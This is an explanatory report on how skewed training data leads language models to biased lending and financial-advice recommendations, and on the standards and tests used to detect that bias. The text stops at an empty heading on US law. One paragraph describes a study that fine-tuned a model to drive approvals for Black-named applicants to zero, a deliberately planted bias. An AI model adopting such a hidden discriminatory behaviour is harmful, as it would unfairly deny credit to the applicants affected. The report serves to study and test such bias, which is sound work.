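# Bias from skewed training data in generative models used for lending and financial advice: testing and safeguards

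## How generative models are used in lending and financial advice

Generative models are computer systems that produce text, images or sound in response to a request. The most important kind for lending and financial advice is the language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from what came before. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Banks use language models for many kinds of office work, researchers have tried using them to make loan decisions, and a large share of the public now asks them about saving and investing.

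Developers train these models on huge collections of text, some of which stereotypes particular groups or records worse treatment of them. A model can repeat those patterns when it suggests refusing a loan or buying a fund. This bias is hard to detect because it seldom shows in a single answer. For example, a refusal that cites high debts reads the same whether or not the applicant's neighborhood influenced the decision.

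### Two cases, from prompt to decision

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model real mortgage applications from HMDA data, the public records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Each prompt told the model to act as a mortgage underwriting assistant and to answer only in a set format. (Underwriting is the lender's assessment of whether a loan is worth the risk.) It gave the applicant's income, the loan amount, the applicant's debts relative to income, the loan relative to the home's value, and the loan's purpose and type. It also gave the neighborhood's income relative to the wider metropolitan area and the minority share of its population. Finally, it listed nine standardized reasons that lenders record for denying an application, from the debt-to-income ratio to a catch-all "other". The model returned two lines, one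 with "approve" or "deny" and the other with the numbers of any denial reasons.

Those two lines are a recommendation to the lender, who makes the decision. In this experiment there was no decision left to make, because a real lender had already refused every application. In practice, an underwriter might read the recommendation alongside the application file and accept or overrule it, or software might act on it without review. After a refusal, the reasons also matter because the applicant can use them to see what to fix before applying again.

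Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot about their money. One respondent was 25, earned around $75,000 and paid $1,700 a month in rent. This person wanted to go out more without reducing their savings, and asked where to put money now that interest rates were falling. The researchers changed the figures to fit a simulated person of 26 with a salary of $68,810 and $24,380 saved, and sent the message to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The reply suggested an emergency fund covering three to six months of essential expenses, a "fun" account with $300 to $600 a month, and automatic investing of perhaps 15 to 25% of gross pay. It also suggested low-cost index funds, which hold a small piece of the whole stock market, for money that could stay invested for five years or more.

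In the study, a second, smaller model turned the advice into dollar amounts: $44,378 to spend over the year, $5,400 for bonds and similar safe holdings, and $12,445 for diversified stock funds. The stock figure is about 18% of gross pay, but either end of the suggested range would have fitted the advice just as well, and the two ends are nearly $7,000 a year apart. A real customer has to work out the amounts alone, and may follow only part of the advice or ignore it. Lending and financial advice differ most in this last step, because a lender with legal duties stands between the model and the loan applicant's outcome, while the person asking a chatbot may be the only check on its answer.

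The consumption layer is the stage at which a lender, adviser or customer receives a model's output and acts on it. Downstream safeguards work at this stage without retraining the model, such as an added instruction in the prompt, a program that screens the output, or a second reader. Banks and customers have to rely heavily on these safeguards because they seldom control the model. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, observed that generative systems often come from a few large outside providers and are not fully transparent to the banks that use them.

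### How a generated recommendation differs from a credit score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. It acquires those probabilities in pretraining, the first stage of learning, when developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the quantity

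L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over every position t in the text. The formula rewards likeness to the text and has no term for truth or fairness. The training data settle what counts as a correct prediction, a point that Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* makes about neural networks in general.

Post-training, the later stages of training, teaches the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Developers train it on examples of good answers, or have people and other models rate its answers and adjust it toward the preferred ones. This is why a chatbot answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions. But the model has already learned the patterns in its pretraining text, and post-training may leave many of them in place.

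A conventional credit model has a much narrower use than a generative model. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes models that predict creditworthiness from credit reports, financial statements and transaction history, and sometimes from rent and utility payments. The lender typically fits such a model to past loans with known outcomes. The model produces a number, such as an estimated chance of default, and the lender chooses the cutoff above which it refuses applicants. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the credit-scoring models at 13 European banks that discussed their AI with supervisors in 2025 used decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of questions about fixed fields, such as whether income is above a certain level or payments have been missed. Modern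 versions add up the results of many trees.

Unlike a credit model, an off-the-shelf language model has not been trained to predict which borrowers default. It takes in whatever the prompt contains, including details that a credit model has no field for, such as a first name or an anxious tone. Its output is text, and the wording can vary. Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so two identical requests can produce different advice. Agarwal and colleagues set their models always to pick the most likely token, so that the same prompt gave the same answer.

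Scoring models and language models differ most in the reasons given for a refusal. With a scoring model, an analyst can measure how much each input moved the score and report the largest contributions, so a refusal cannot be traced to a field the model does not have. The mortgage prompt described above gave no credit score, employment record or statement of the applicant's cash, yet the list of reasons the model could choose from included "credit history", "employment history" and "insufficient cash". A language model can produce these phrases without the relevant information because they appear so often in the refusals it learned from.

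Conventional models can also be biased. Machado warned that historical data in retail credit may embed structural biases, which any type of model trained on those data can learn. Training data are skewed when they under-represent some groups, stereotype them or record worse treatment of them. A credit model's skewed data come from loan files, while a language model's can come from any text on the internet.

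The groups in question are mostly defined by protected characteristics, which are traits such as race, sex or religion on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Neither of the two prompts above states a protected characteristic, but both may contain a proxy, a detail that is not itself protected but indicates a characteristic that is. Names and neighborhoods are often proxies. The minority share of the population in the mortgage prompt is a very direct one. The saver's message contains nothing as obvious, but its vocabulary and worries may still indicate a protected characteristic.

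### Where lenders and customers use these models

Most published figures on AI in finance count all kinds of AI together, which makes language models appear more involved in credit decisions than anyone has shown. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 74% of respondents had AI for customer support at pilot stage or beyond and 54% had it for credit risk modelling, but the second figure may consist largely of decision trees and similar models. Agarwal and colleagues cite industry figures, also covering all kinds of AI, that 38% of mortgage lenders were using AI in 2024 and that 63% of those lenders relied on outside products for document classification, underwriting and risk scoring.

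Where sources separate generative AI from other AI, its confirmed uses are mostly clerical and conversational. GAO found in May 2025 that financial institutions used it in limited cases, generally to make employees more productive. One regional institution was piloting an internal chatbot that answered staff questions about policies. A large one was testing tools to summarize customer interactions and search legal documents, and some banks were training models on call-center conversations so the software could suggest responses to staff. Adoption has since spread. In February 2026, Machado listed IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support as the main areas for generative AI in large European banks. By November, 85% of the banks the ECB supervises used generative AI in some form, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026).

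The evidence reviewed here includes almost no cases of lenders using off-the-shelf language models to score borrowers. The most direct evidence is in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which records the talks with those 13 banks. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, but none used generative AI for it. They cited development time, cost and trustworthiness, and preferred systems tailored to particular kinds of loan. GAO's account is consistent with this. It cites the US Treasury as saying that institutions confined generative AI to tasks where they could accept less explanation of the output, which would rule out decisions to refuse someone credit.

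This evidence is tentative because the banks described their own practices, Singh and colleagues caution against generalizing from so few banks, and the talks took place between May and August 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. The 85% figure does not account for banks that have since begun using language models on credit files. Judging by what lenders buy from vendors, some probably use the models to support underwriting by sorting documents and extracting figures from them. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy a large share of US mortgages from lenders, evidently expect lenders to use AI of some kind, since the rules they issued in December 2025 and April 2026 respectively require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. As far as the public evidence shows, language models have chosen denial reasons only in experiments, such as the one by Agarwal and colleagues.

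It is also uncertain how much human involvement would protect against bad recommendations. The banks in the ECB's workshops mostly used their conventional AI to support human credit decisions, though they automated decisions on some small retail loans. They did not agree on what human involvement meant, and in some cases it meant only explaining the decision to a customer who asked.

Use by the public is much better established. Choukhmane and colleagues cite surveys from 2025 in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain reported using language models for financial guidance. In their own sample, 48% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months, most often about saving or investing. They recruited that sample through an online survey platform, whose members may be more willing than most people to try a chatbot, so the 48% figure supports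 the earlier surveys less than it appears to. Consumer Reports asserts that consumers are not demanding chatbots for financial advice at scale, which is hard to reconcile with the survey results unless it refers to the assistants that banks include in their own apps. People mostly use ChatGPT, a general product not optimized for household finance. In Consumer Reports' survey of 4,073 US adults, 75% had at least some worry that financial firms' use of AI might produce biased or unfair results.

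### The gap that already exists

Lending outcomes were unequal long before language models existed. In 2023, US lenders denied first-lien conventional home purchase loans (loans with first claim on the home and no government backing) to 16.6% of Black applicants, 12.0% of Hispanic White applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. These rates come from the *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, which uses Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) data from 5,113 institutions. The rates have probably changed since, as Clark (2026) reports lower denial rates for most types of mortgage in *Mortgage Denial Rates Largely Decline in 2025*.

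A Black applicant was thus nearly three times as likely to meet a refusal. It does not follow that lenders treated equally qualified people differently, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose every lender refuses 5% of applicants with strong finances and 30% of those with weak ones, and ignores race entirely. If 40% of one group and 10% of another have weak finances, the lenders will refuse 15% of the first group and 7.5% of the second. To tell this situation from discrimination one needs to know the finances, and the CFPB notes that HMDA data leave out some legitimate credit-risk factors. For that reason regulators generally do not judge a lender on these data alone. (Whether a lender may fairly rely on a factor that itself reflects past discrimination is a separate question, and partly a legal one.)

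The raw gap in denial rates can also understate the disparity, because it leaves out people who never apply and applicants who drop out partway. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC, 2026) notes that a growing number of people who want a home don't apply because they clearly can't afford one at current prices and interest rates. In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) examined over 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than White borrowers to end with an incomplete application, after controlling for applicant, loan, lender and neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues cite work in which racial disparities persisted after accounting for credit score, income, debts, loan size and home value. That is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the raw rates, though other factors could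 still explain some of the disparity.

A tester can submit the same application to a language model again with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human lender's past decisions. A scenario test gives the model realistic cases and measures how its recommendations change when a person's apparent identity changes. Each case is written as a matched pair, two versions that differ only in the identity cue, the detail that signals group membership. Income, debts and savings are the same in both versions, so financial differences between real groups of applicants cannot explain a difference in the recommendations.

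## How skewed training data shapes a recommendation

A model may recommend approval for one version of a matched pair and denial for the other by chance, if its output is generated with some randomness. Otherwise the difference comes from something the model learned about the identity cue, which it could have learned at any stage from pretraining to a lender's own adjustments.

Most of the evidence on these stages concerns gender and occupations in small open models, since few developers publish both their training text and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Very little of it concerns credit. Some researchers changed the training data and observed the effect, which can establish a cause. Others found only a correlation between skew in the data and skew in the output.

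### Groups missing from the text

Pretraining adds up the model's errors over every token, so a group that seldom appears in the text has little effect on the total. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is about people who save and borrow through informal lending circles, and the model predicts those passages about as well as any others. Halving its error on them would cut the total error by 0.05%. Cutting its error on all the other passages by 1% would cut the total by about 1%, roughly twenty times as much. Training therefore mostly improves predictions for common cases, and the model may treat an unusual applicant as if the common patterns applied.

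Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, measured how women appear in Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones. "Homemaker" had the largest female share, at 85%. In most occupations, women had a smaller share in the text than in the US workforce.

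The researchers then gave OLMo 7B, a model pretrained on Dolma, neutral openings about each occupation to continue. For business and finance jobs, the split between male and female words was on average 26 percentage points away from even in the corpus and 31 points away in the model's output, so the model somewhat enlarged the imbalance. Occupations that leaned male in the corpus also tended to lean male in the output. This is a correlation, because Thaler and colleagues did not retrain the model on a rebalanced version of Dolma.

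In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) took an extreme case of narrow training data, training a small model only on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They found features inside the model that responded to the novels' themes, most prominently gender and kinship. They describe no second model trained on different novels, so it is hard to tell how much of this result comes from the choice of books and how much would appear with any English fiction.

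### Stereotyped associations

A group can also appear often but in bad company. Researchers measure the company a word keeps with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))].

In a corpus of 1,000,000 passages, a nationality might appear in 10,000 and the word "lazy" in 5,000. If the two were unrelated, they should appear together in 1% × 0.5% of the passages, which is 50. If they appear together in 200, that is four times the chance figure, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A PMI of zero means the words appear together as often as chance predicts.

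Suppose "diligent" is just as common as "lazy" but appears with the nationality only 100 times. Its PMI is 1 bit, so the corpus leans toward "lazy" by 1 bit. Pretraining rewards a model for matching this lean, whether or not the passages are accurate.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (LLM stands for large language model), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked such leans throughout training, using over 780 checkpoints from several families of open models. Their main tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, use pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one with the stereotype reversed, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A model with no overall lean would score 50%.

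In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), most of the rise in bias came in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. The model favored the stereotyped sentence in 46% of the CrowS-Pairs items before training, 58% after 130,000 steps and 60% when pretraining ended. On the pairs about socioeconomic status and occupation, which are perhaps the closest to lending, the figure rose from 47% to 71% over pretraining.

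To connect the bias with the training text, Yahia and colleagues calculated the PMI lean of each sentence pair in samples of the models' training data, counting words as co-occurring if they appeared within 40 words of each other. They then checked whether the models showed the strongest preferences on the pairs with the strongest lean. There was no relationship at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onward there was a positive one in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both sets of sentences. It held after they controlled for sentence length and word frequency.

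They show its size only in charts. The correlations they report as numbers are much higher, between 0.80 and 0.96 overall, but those are between the bias score and the model's general skill at predicting text across checkpoints. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

Correlation does not show whether the word pairings cause the bias. A later version of *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) added an experiment that tested this directly. The model had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The accountant phoned the secretary because he needed a signature", for example, "he" is the accountant. Models tend to do better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession.

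The researchers took a stretch of OLMo 2's pretraining text, found the documents that mentioned the relevant professions and swapped the gender of the pronouns. They then retrained the model on the edited text from the checkpoint just before that stretch. In one run on the 1B model, they changed 12.1% of the documents but only 0.6% of the tokens, since a pronoun is a single short word. Across all the gender runs, they changed between 0.4% and 0.7% of the tokens.

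Bias fell after the edits, so the pairings of pronouns and professions were one cause of it. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that the text they altered does not account for all of the bias, but they plot the reduction without stating what share the edits explain. In a companion experiment on factual knowledge, the researchers removed the documents in which the two halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", appeared together. The models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gave the most common answer, which gives some idea of how much can remain after such edits.

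One likely reason is that the researchers edited the text for only 500 training steps, after the 1B model had already trained for 5,500 steps on unedited text. The model may have kept what it learned in those earlier steps. The experiment therefore shows that pairings matter, but not how much of a finished model's bias comes from them.

### Records of past unequal decisions

Text can carry a bias without containing a prejudiced word. A news article that correctly reports the higher denial rate for Black mortgage applicants associates them with denial, and a model trained on thousands of such articles may learn to expect it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) suggests that language models could acquire bias in loan recommendations both from prejudiced content and from correlations between group and credit outcomes, but it does not claim to have traced either kind of bias to the training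 text. Economists make a similar distinction between discrimination out of dislike and discrimination based on group averages.

Skewed training data shapes a recommendation more directly when the data consist of past decisions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes research in which a model trained on past mortgage decisions reproduced and amplified their racial bias. It attributes the increase to the goal of maximizing accuracy. The paper does not identify the model as a language model, but the reasoning applies to any model that predicts decisions.

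A lender might have approved 60% of one group and 40% of another, although the two groups look identical on paper. A model trained on those decisions would be most accurate if it predicted approval for everyone in the first group and denial for everyone in the second, which would widen the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. Real loan files contain income and debts, which settle most cases, so the effect would be strongest among borderline applicants. Removing race from the file would not necessarily help, because a neighborhood or a name could serve as a proxy for it.

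### Filtering the corpus

Before pretraining, developers discard most of the raw text they collect. A common kind of filter scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good, then keeps the highest-scoring pages. If a group writes in a different style, or others write about it mainly on low-scoring sites, the filter can reduce that group's presence in the training data, though it can also remove abuse.

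The study by Yahia and colleagues is informative here because it compared 25 models of the same size whose developers had varied only the recipe for the pretraining data. That makes it a genuine intervention on the data. The results were mixed:

- Removing text from Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it moved the race score in opposite directions on the two.
- Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.
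- Combining two corpora had no steady effect. The models trained on a single corpus scored 61.0% and 61.9% on StereoSet. Mixtures with 25% and 50% of the second corpus fell between them, at 61.8% and 61.4%, but a mixture with 75% scored 63.5%, higher than either.

Some of these differences may be noise. Separately, Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.9 percentage points, about as much as the largest filtering effect above. Their scores on the pairs about physical appearance, of which there are only 72, spanned 19 points. The seed may matter less for the recipe models because they are larger, but a developer would be unwise to choose a filter based on a single training run.

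### Human ratings and the rest of post-training

The ratings used in post-training could reduce bias if raters reject stereotyped answers, but they could also miss the kind of bias that matters in lending. Raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, while detecting unequal treatment requires comparing answers to different prompts, such as those in a matched pair. Raters may give a polite, well-argued denial a high rating regardless of who the applicant is.

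Thaler and colleagues examined the comparisons between accepted and rejected answers that developers used to train one version of OLMo 7B. The imbalance between male and female words averaged 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones, so training would have pushed the model toward a more even split. The trained model went past an even split and over-represented women in most occupations. The preferences came from a model rather than people, so the finding doesn't establish what human raters reward. It is also only a correlation, because nobody retrained the model with different preferences.

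Yahia and colleagues found little overall change after pretraining. OLMo 2 1B scored 58.8% on CrowS-Pairs just before post-training and 59.7% after it. Scores for individual categories changed slightly more. Race fell from 57.9% to 56.3%, and nationality rose from 54.6% to 57.9%.

They also added random noise to a model's internal representation of the identity word, "Italy" in the example above, to disrupt whatever triggers the stereotyped preference. They then copied undisturbed values back in, one position at a time, and measured how much of the preference returned. Values from the pretrained model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as that model's own values did, and the reverse was also true. The result held for three families of small models. It suggests that post-training leaves the learned association in place and adjusts how strongly it shows.

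A different measure shows more change during training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not mention, and recorded the gender the model gave them. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times after a last stage of training on tasks with checkable solutions. If the pretrained model had made half of the workers women, an odds ratio of 3.14 would mean that 76% were women after the last stage.

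Part of the first jump may be due to the prompts. The pretrained model received the opening of a story to complete, while the later versions received an instruction to write a story. The three later versions all had the same kind of prompt, but the uncertainty ranges around their figures overlap a good deal.

These findings are compatible with those of Yahia and colleagues. Post-training made women more common in OLMo 3's stories across occupations, but carpenters and mechanics remained by far the least likely to be women. Post-training might similarly lead a model to approve more loan applicants from every group while leaving the differences between groups unchanged. A tester who checked only whether approvals had risen would miss those differences.

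### Fine-tuning on a lender's files

A lender can fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on the lender's own past applications and decisions. The training works as before, except that the text to predict is now "approve" or "deny" at the end of an application. The staff's past decisions serve as the correct answers, so the model learns to reproduce whatever pattern the staff followed, fair or unfair.

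The best test would fine-tune one copy of a language model on a lender's real files and another on the same files with the unequal decisions corrected, and compare their recommendations. No published test seems to have done this. Researchers have examined the denial reasons that a finance-tuned model chose, but that model was tuned on general financial material rather than one lender's decisions.

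*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests whether a model holds hidden group information that a small change can activate. It fine-tunes a model on 500 pairs of mortgage applications to drive approvals for Black names to zero while keeping those for White names steady, adjusting only 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters. Because the training target was itself discriminatory, the experiment does not measure what a model would learn from an ordinary loan file.

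Evidence from outside finance suggests that a lender could not predict the effect by inspecting its files. To find the source of the shift toward women, Gadhia and colleagues searched the example answers used to fine-tune OLMo 3. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the occupations in question were male. Neither figure explains why the odds of a woman more than doubled. A lender could learn something about its past decisions by counting the approvals and denials for each group in its files, but it would still have to test the tuned model.

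### How sampling enlarges a lean

So far the bias is a matter of probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how the software chooses a token from them. At temperature τ, an option with original probability pᵢ gets the new probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling, and about 69% and 31% after it. As the temperature approaches zero, the split approaches 100/0 and the model picks the more likely answer every time, even though its training has not changed.

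Always picking the model's likeliest answer can exaggerate or conceal a difference in loan recommendations. If changing an applicant's name lowers the probability of "approve" from 52% to 48%, the model will approve one applicant and deny the other every time. If the change lowers it from 90% to 70%, the model will approve both, although the difference in probability is five times as large. The mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues used this setting, so any difference that did not cross 50% would stay hidden.

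In practice the effect of temperature varies. Gadhia and colleagues tried four settings from 0.2 to 1.0 and found that the model was less likely to assume a woman at higher temperatures, with the odds an estimated 60% or so lower at 1.0 than at 0.2. Thaler and colleagues tested a narrower range, comparing 0.7 with 1.0, along with two other ways of restricting the choice of tokens, and found that the settings hardly mattered. A story or a paragraph also involves hundreds of choices, so the arithmetic for a single choice between two words is only a rough guide. It fits a one-word answer such as "approve" much better.

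### Training on model-generated text

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and the web pages they collect contain more and more of this text. If sampling from the older model exaggerated a bias, the newer model learns the exaggerated bias.

If developers sample a model with the 60/40 lean at a temperature of 0.5 and train a new model only on the output, the new model will have a lean of 69/31, by a simple calculation. Repeating the process increases the lean to 84/16, then 96/4. If half of each new model's training text still comes from the original source, the lean stops growing at 75/25. At a temperature of 1, it stays at 60/40 on average.

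These figures describe an idealized loop, not a real model. Developers also select and edit generated text, and the model that produces it may have different biases from web text. The preference data that Thaler and colleagues examined came from a model, yet the preferred answers had a more even balance of men and women than the rejected ones. Stories from a post-trained OLMo 3 would likewise pass on a surplus of women. Generated text passes on the biases of the model that wrote it, and the direction of those biases depends on that model's post-training.

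### From stereotype scores to loan decisions

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. The sentences don't mention income, debt or a request for money, and none of the benchmarks in these experiments measures a loan decision. A bias score of 60% therefore doesn't show whether the financial details in a loan application would entirely outweigh a stereotype or whether the stereotype would change the decision in a borderline case. Thaler and colleagues cite earlier research in which measures of bias in a model's internal representations did not correlate strongly with its behavior on practical tasks.

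Even benchmarks designed for the same purpose can give different results. Yahia and colleagues also tested the OLMo 2 models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. The two smaller models tended to choose particular answer letters whatever the question. Because BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, this tendency may have pushed the bias scores close to zero, while the sentence pairs still showed bias. The mortgage prompt described earlier, which asked for the numbers of the denial reasons, could have a similar problem if a model tends to choose certain positions in a list.

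An overall score can also hide biases in opposite directions. After post-training, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 59.7% of pairs overall, but in 71% of the pairs about disability and only 41% of those about sexual orientation.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* reports that several open models made different loan recommendations for applicants who were identical except for an indicator of race. To trace such a difference to the training data, researchers would have to edit the training text, retrain the model and give both versions the same applications, adapting the method Nadkarni and colleagues used for pronouns. Only developers and researchers with full access to the training data can do this, so a lender that buys a finished model can test only its recommendations.

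## Deciding which differences are unfair

Before testing a model's recommendations, a tester has to decide which differences between groups would count as unfair. Several standards are reasonable, and the same loan decisions can pass one and fail another, so a tester who measures first can then choose a standard the model passes. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) call this "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking) in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, and point out that practitioners may do it unintentionally. The choice of standard also determines whether the tester needs to know who repaid or only what the model recommended.

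### Four standards

In the formulas below, A and B are two groups, and P(X | Y) means the share of cases with Y that also have X.

Under the matched-pair standard, a recommendation should not change when only the identity cue changes. If R(x, a) is the recommendation for an applicant with finances x and identity cue a, then for every x

R(x, a) = R(x, b).

The usual measure is the share of pairs in which the two recommendations differ. It needs no repayment data, so a lender can use it on a newly bought model. But it is adequate only if everything in x is fair to use. If x includes the minority share of the neighborhood, as in the mortgage prompt described earlier, a model could give both versions of every pair the same recommendation and still penalize people in minority neighborhoods.

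Equal approval compares whole groups: P(approve | A) = P(approve | B). Testers usually report the approval ratio,

P(approve | B) / P(approve | A),

where A is the group with the highest approval rate. By a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines of 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a warning sign. It is not a legal threshold for lending, and it can miss large gaps when most people get loans. For the 2023 mortgage denial rates given earlier, 16.6% for Black and 5.8% for non-Hispanic White applicants, the ratio is 83.4 / 94.2, or 0.89, if everyone else counts as approved. That passes comfortably despite the nearly threefold gap in refusals. A low ratio can mislead too. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, note that it may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness.

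Equal error rates take repayment into account. A lender can refuse someone who would have repaid or approve someone who then defaults, and this standard requires both mistakes to be equally common in each group:

P(refuse | would repay, A) = P(refuse | would repay, B)

P(approve | would default, A) = P(approve | would default, B).

The practical difficulty is that nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the tester has to estimate it.

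The last standard, calibration, requires risk estimates to be equally accurate for each group. Of the applicants to whom a model gives a 90% chance of repaying, 90% should repay whichever group they belong to:

P(repay | estimate = s, A) = P(repay | estimate = s, B) = s.

A language model that returns only "approve" or "deny" gives no risk estimate to check. Coots and colleagues explain why comparing default rates among approved borrowers doesn't work as a substitute. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and approves everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most approved applicants in one group have a 2% risk and most in the other have a 9% risk, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same cutoff to both.

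### Two groups with different repayment rates

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In both groups, 90% of applicants with strong finances would repay, as would 40% of those with weak finances. Group A has 800 strong applicants and 200 weak ones, and Group B has 400 strong and 600 weak. Overall, 80% of Group A and 60% of Group B would repay. The lender ignores group membership, approves every strong applicant and refuses every weak one.

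| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Refusals among those who would repay | 10% | 40% |
| Approvals among those who would default | 40% | 10% |

The lender passes the matched-pair standard because two people with the same finances get the same answer. Its risk estimates are also equally accurate for both groups. But the approval ratio is only 0.5, and a member of Group B who would repay is four times as likely to be refused as one in Group A.

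The lender could equalize approval rates by approving 400 of the weak applicants in Group B. Only 65% of Group B's approved borrowers would then repay, and two-thirds of the weak applicants in Group B would get loans, while none in Group A would. To equalize wrongful refusals at 10%, the lender would have to approve 450 of the weak applicants in Group B. It would then lend to 77.5% of the people in Group B who would default, compared with 40% in Group A.

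A better model would reduce these conflicts but not remove them all. Even perfect predictions would leave approval rates of 80% and 60%, a ratio of 0.75, because those are the shares of each group that would repay. Short of perfect prediction, equal error rates can also conflict with equal repayment among approved borrowers. Let r be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of those people whom the lender approves, and v the share of approved borrowers who repay. The share of would-be defaulters who get loans is then

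f = t × r / (1 − r) × (1 − v) / v.

In the table, f is 0.9 × 4 × 1/9 = 40% for Group A and 0.6 × 1.5 × 1/9 = 10% for Group B. If two groups have the same t and v but different r, their values of f must differ as long as some approved borrowers default.

Which standard to use depends partly on why repayment rates differ. Someone who thinks past exclusion caused the gap may not accept it as grounds for more exclusion. But a loan that a borrower cannot repay also harms the borrower. For a language model, the matched-pair standard is the natural place to start, because a change in the identity cue alone gives no information about the applicant's finances. The tester should also calculate approval ratios on a realistic mix of applicants, to find proxies that matched pairs miss because they hold them constant.

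### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

These standards correspond only loosely to the law. The matched-pair standard comes closest to disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. In US lending, the main source of law is Regulation B, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Under its official interpretation, the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". This matters because software has no conscious intent.

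The commentary also forbids discrimination based on the race of other residents in the neighborhood of the property that secures the loan. The earlier mortgage prompt includes a figure for minority population, so a lender that used it would risk a violation even if the prompt never mentioned the applicant's race.

Disparate impact is an unjustified difference in outcomes produced by a rule that looks neutral. A claim has three steps, described across Coots et al. and Zollo et al. First, the person suing must show that a specific policy produces a statistically significant disparity. Second, the lender must show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate objective. In lending, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification and have rejected appeals to "market forces". Third, even a justified policy must be replaced if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same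 objective.

In the example above, the approval ratio of 0.5 would support the first step. The lender would answer that weak applicants default 60% of the time. Anyone searching for an alternative would then check whether more information could identify good borrowers among them. If rent records showed that 50 weak applicants in Group A and 150 in Group B repay as reliably as strong ones, approving them would raise the ratio to 550/850, or 0.65, without raising the default rate.

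Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, ran this kind of search on 20,000 applications to a lender in Southern Europe. A simple scoring model that excluded sensitive attributes had an approval ratio of 0.67 for a marginalized group. A more accurate neural network lowered the ratio to 0.58. Adjusting the weight of past cases in training raised it to 0.85 and lowered AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, by about 0.011. That is a small loss, but one lender's data is not enough to establish how often an alternative with so little loss exists.

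### US law in December 2026

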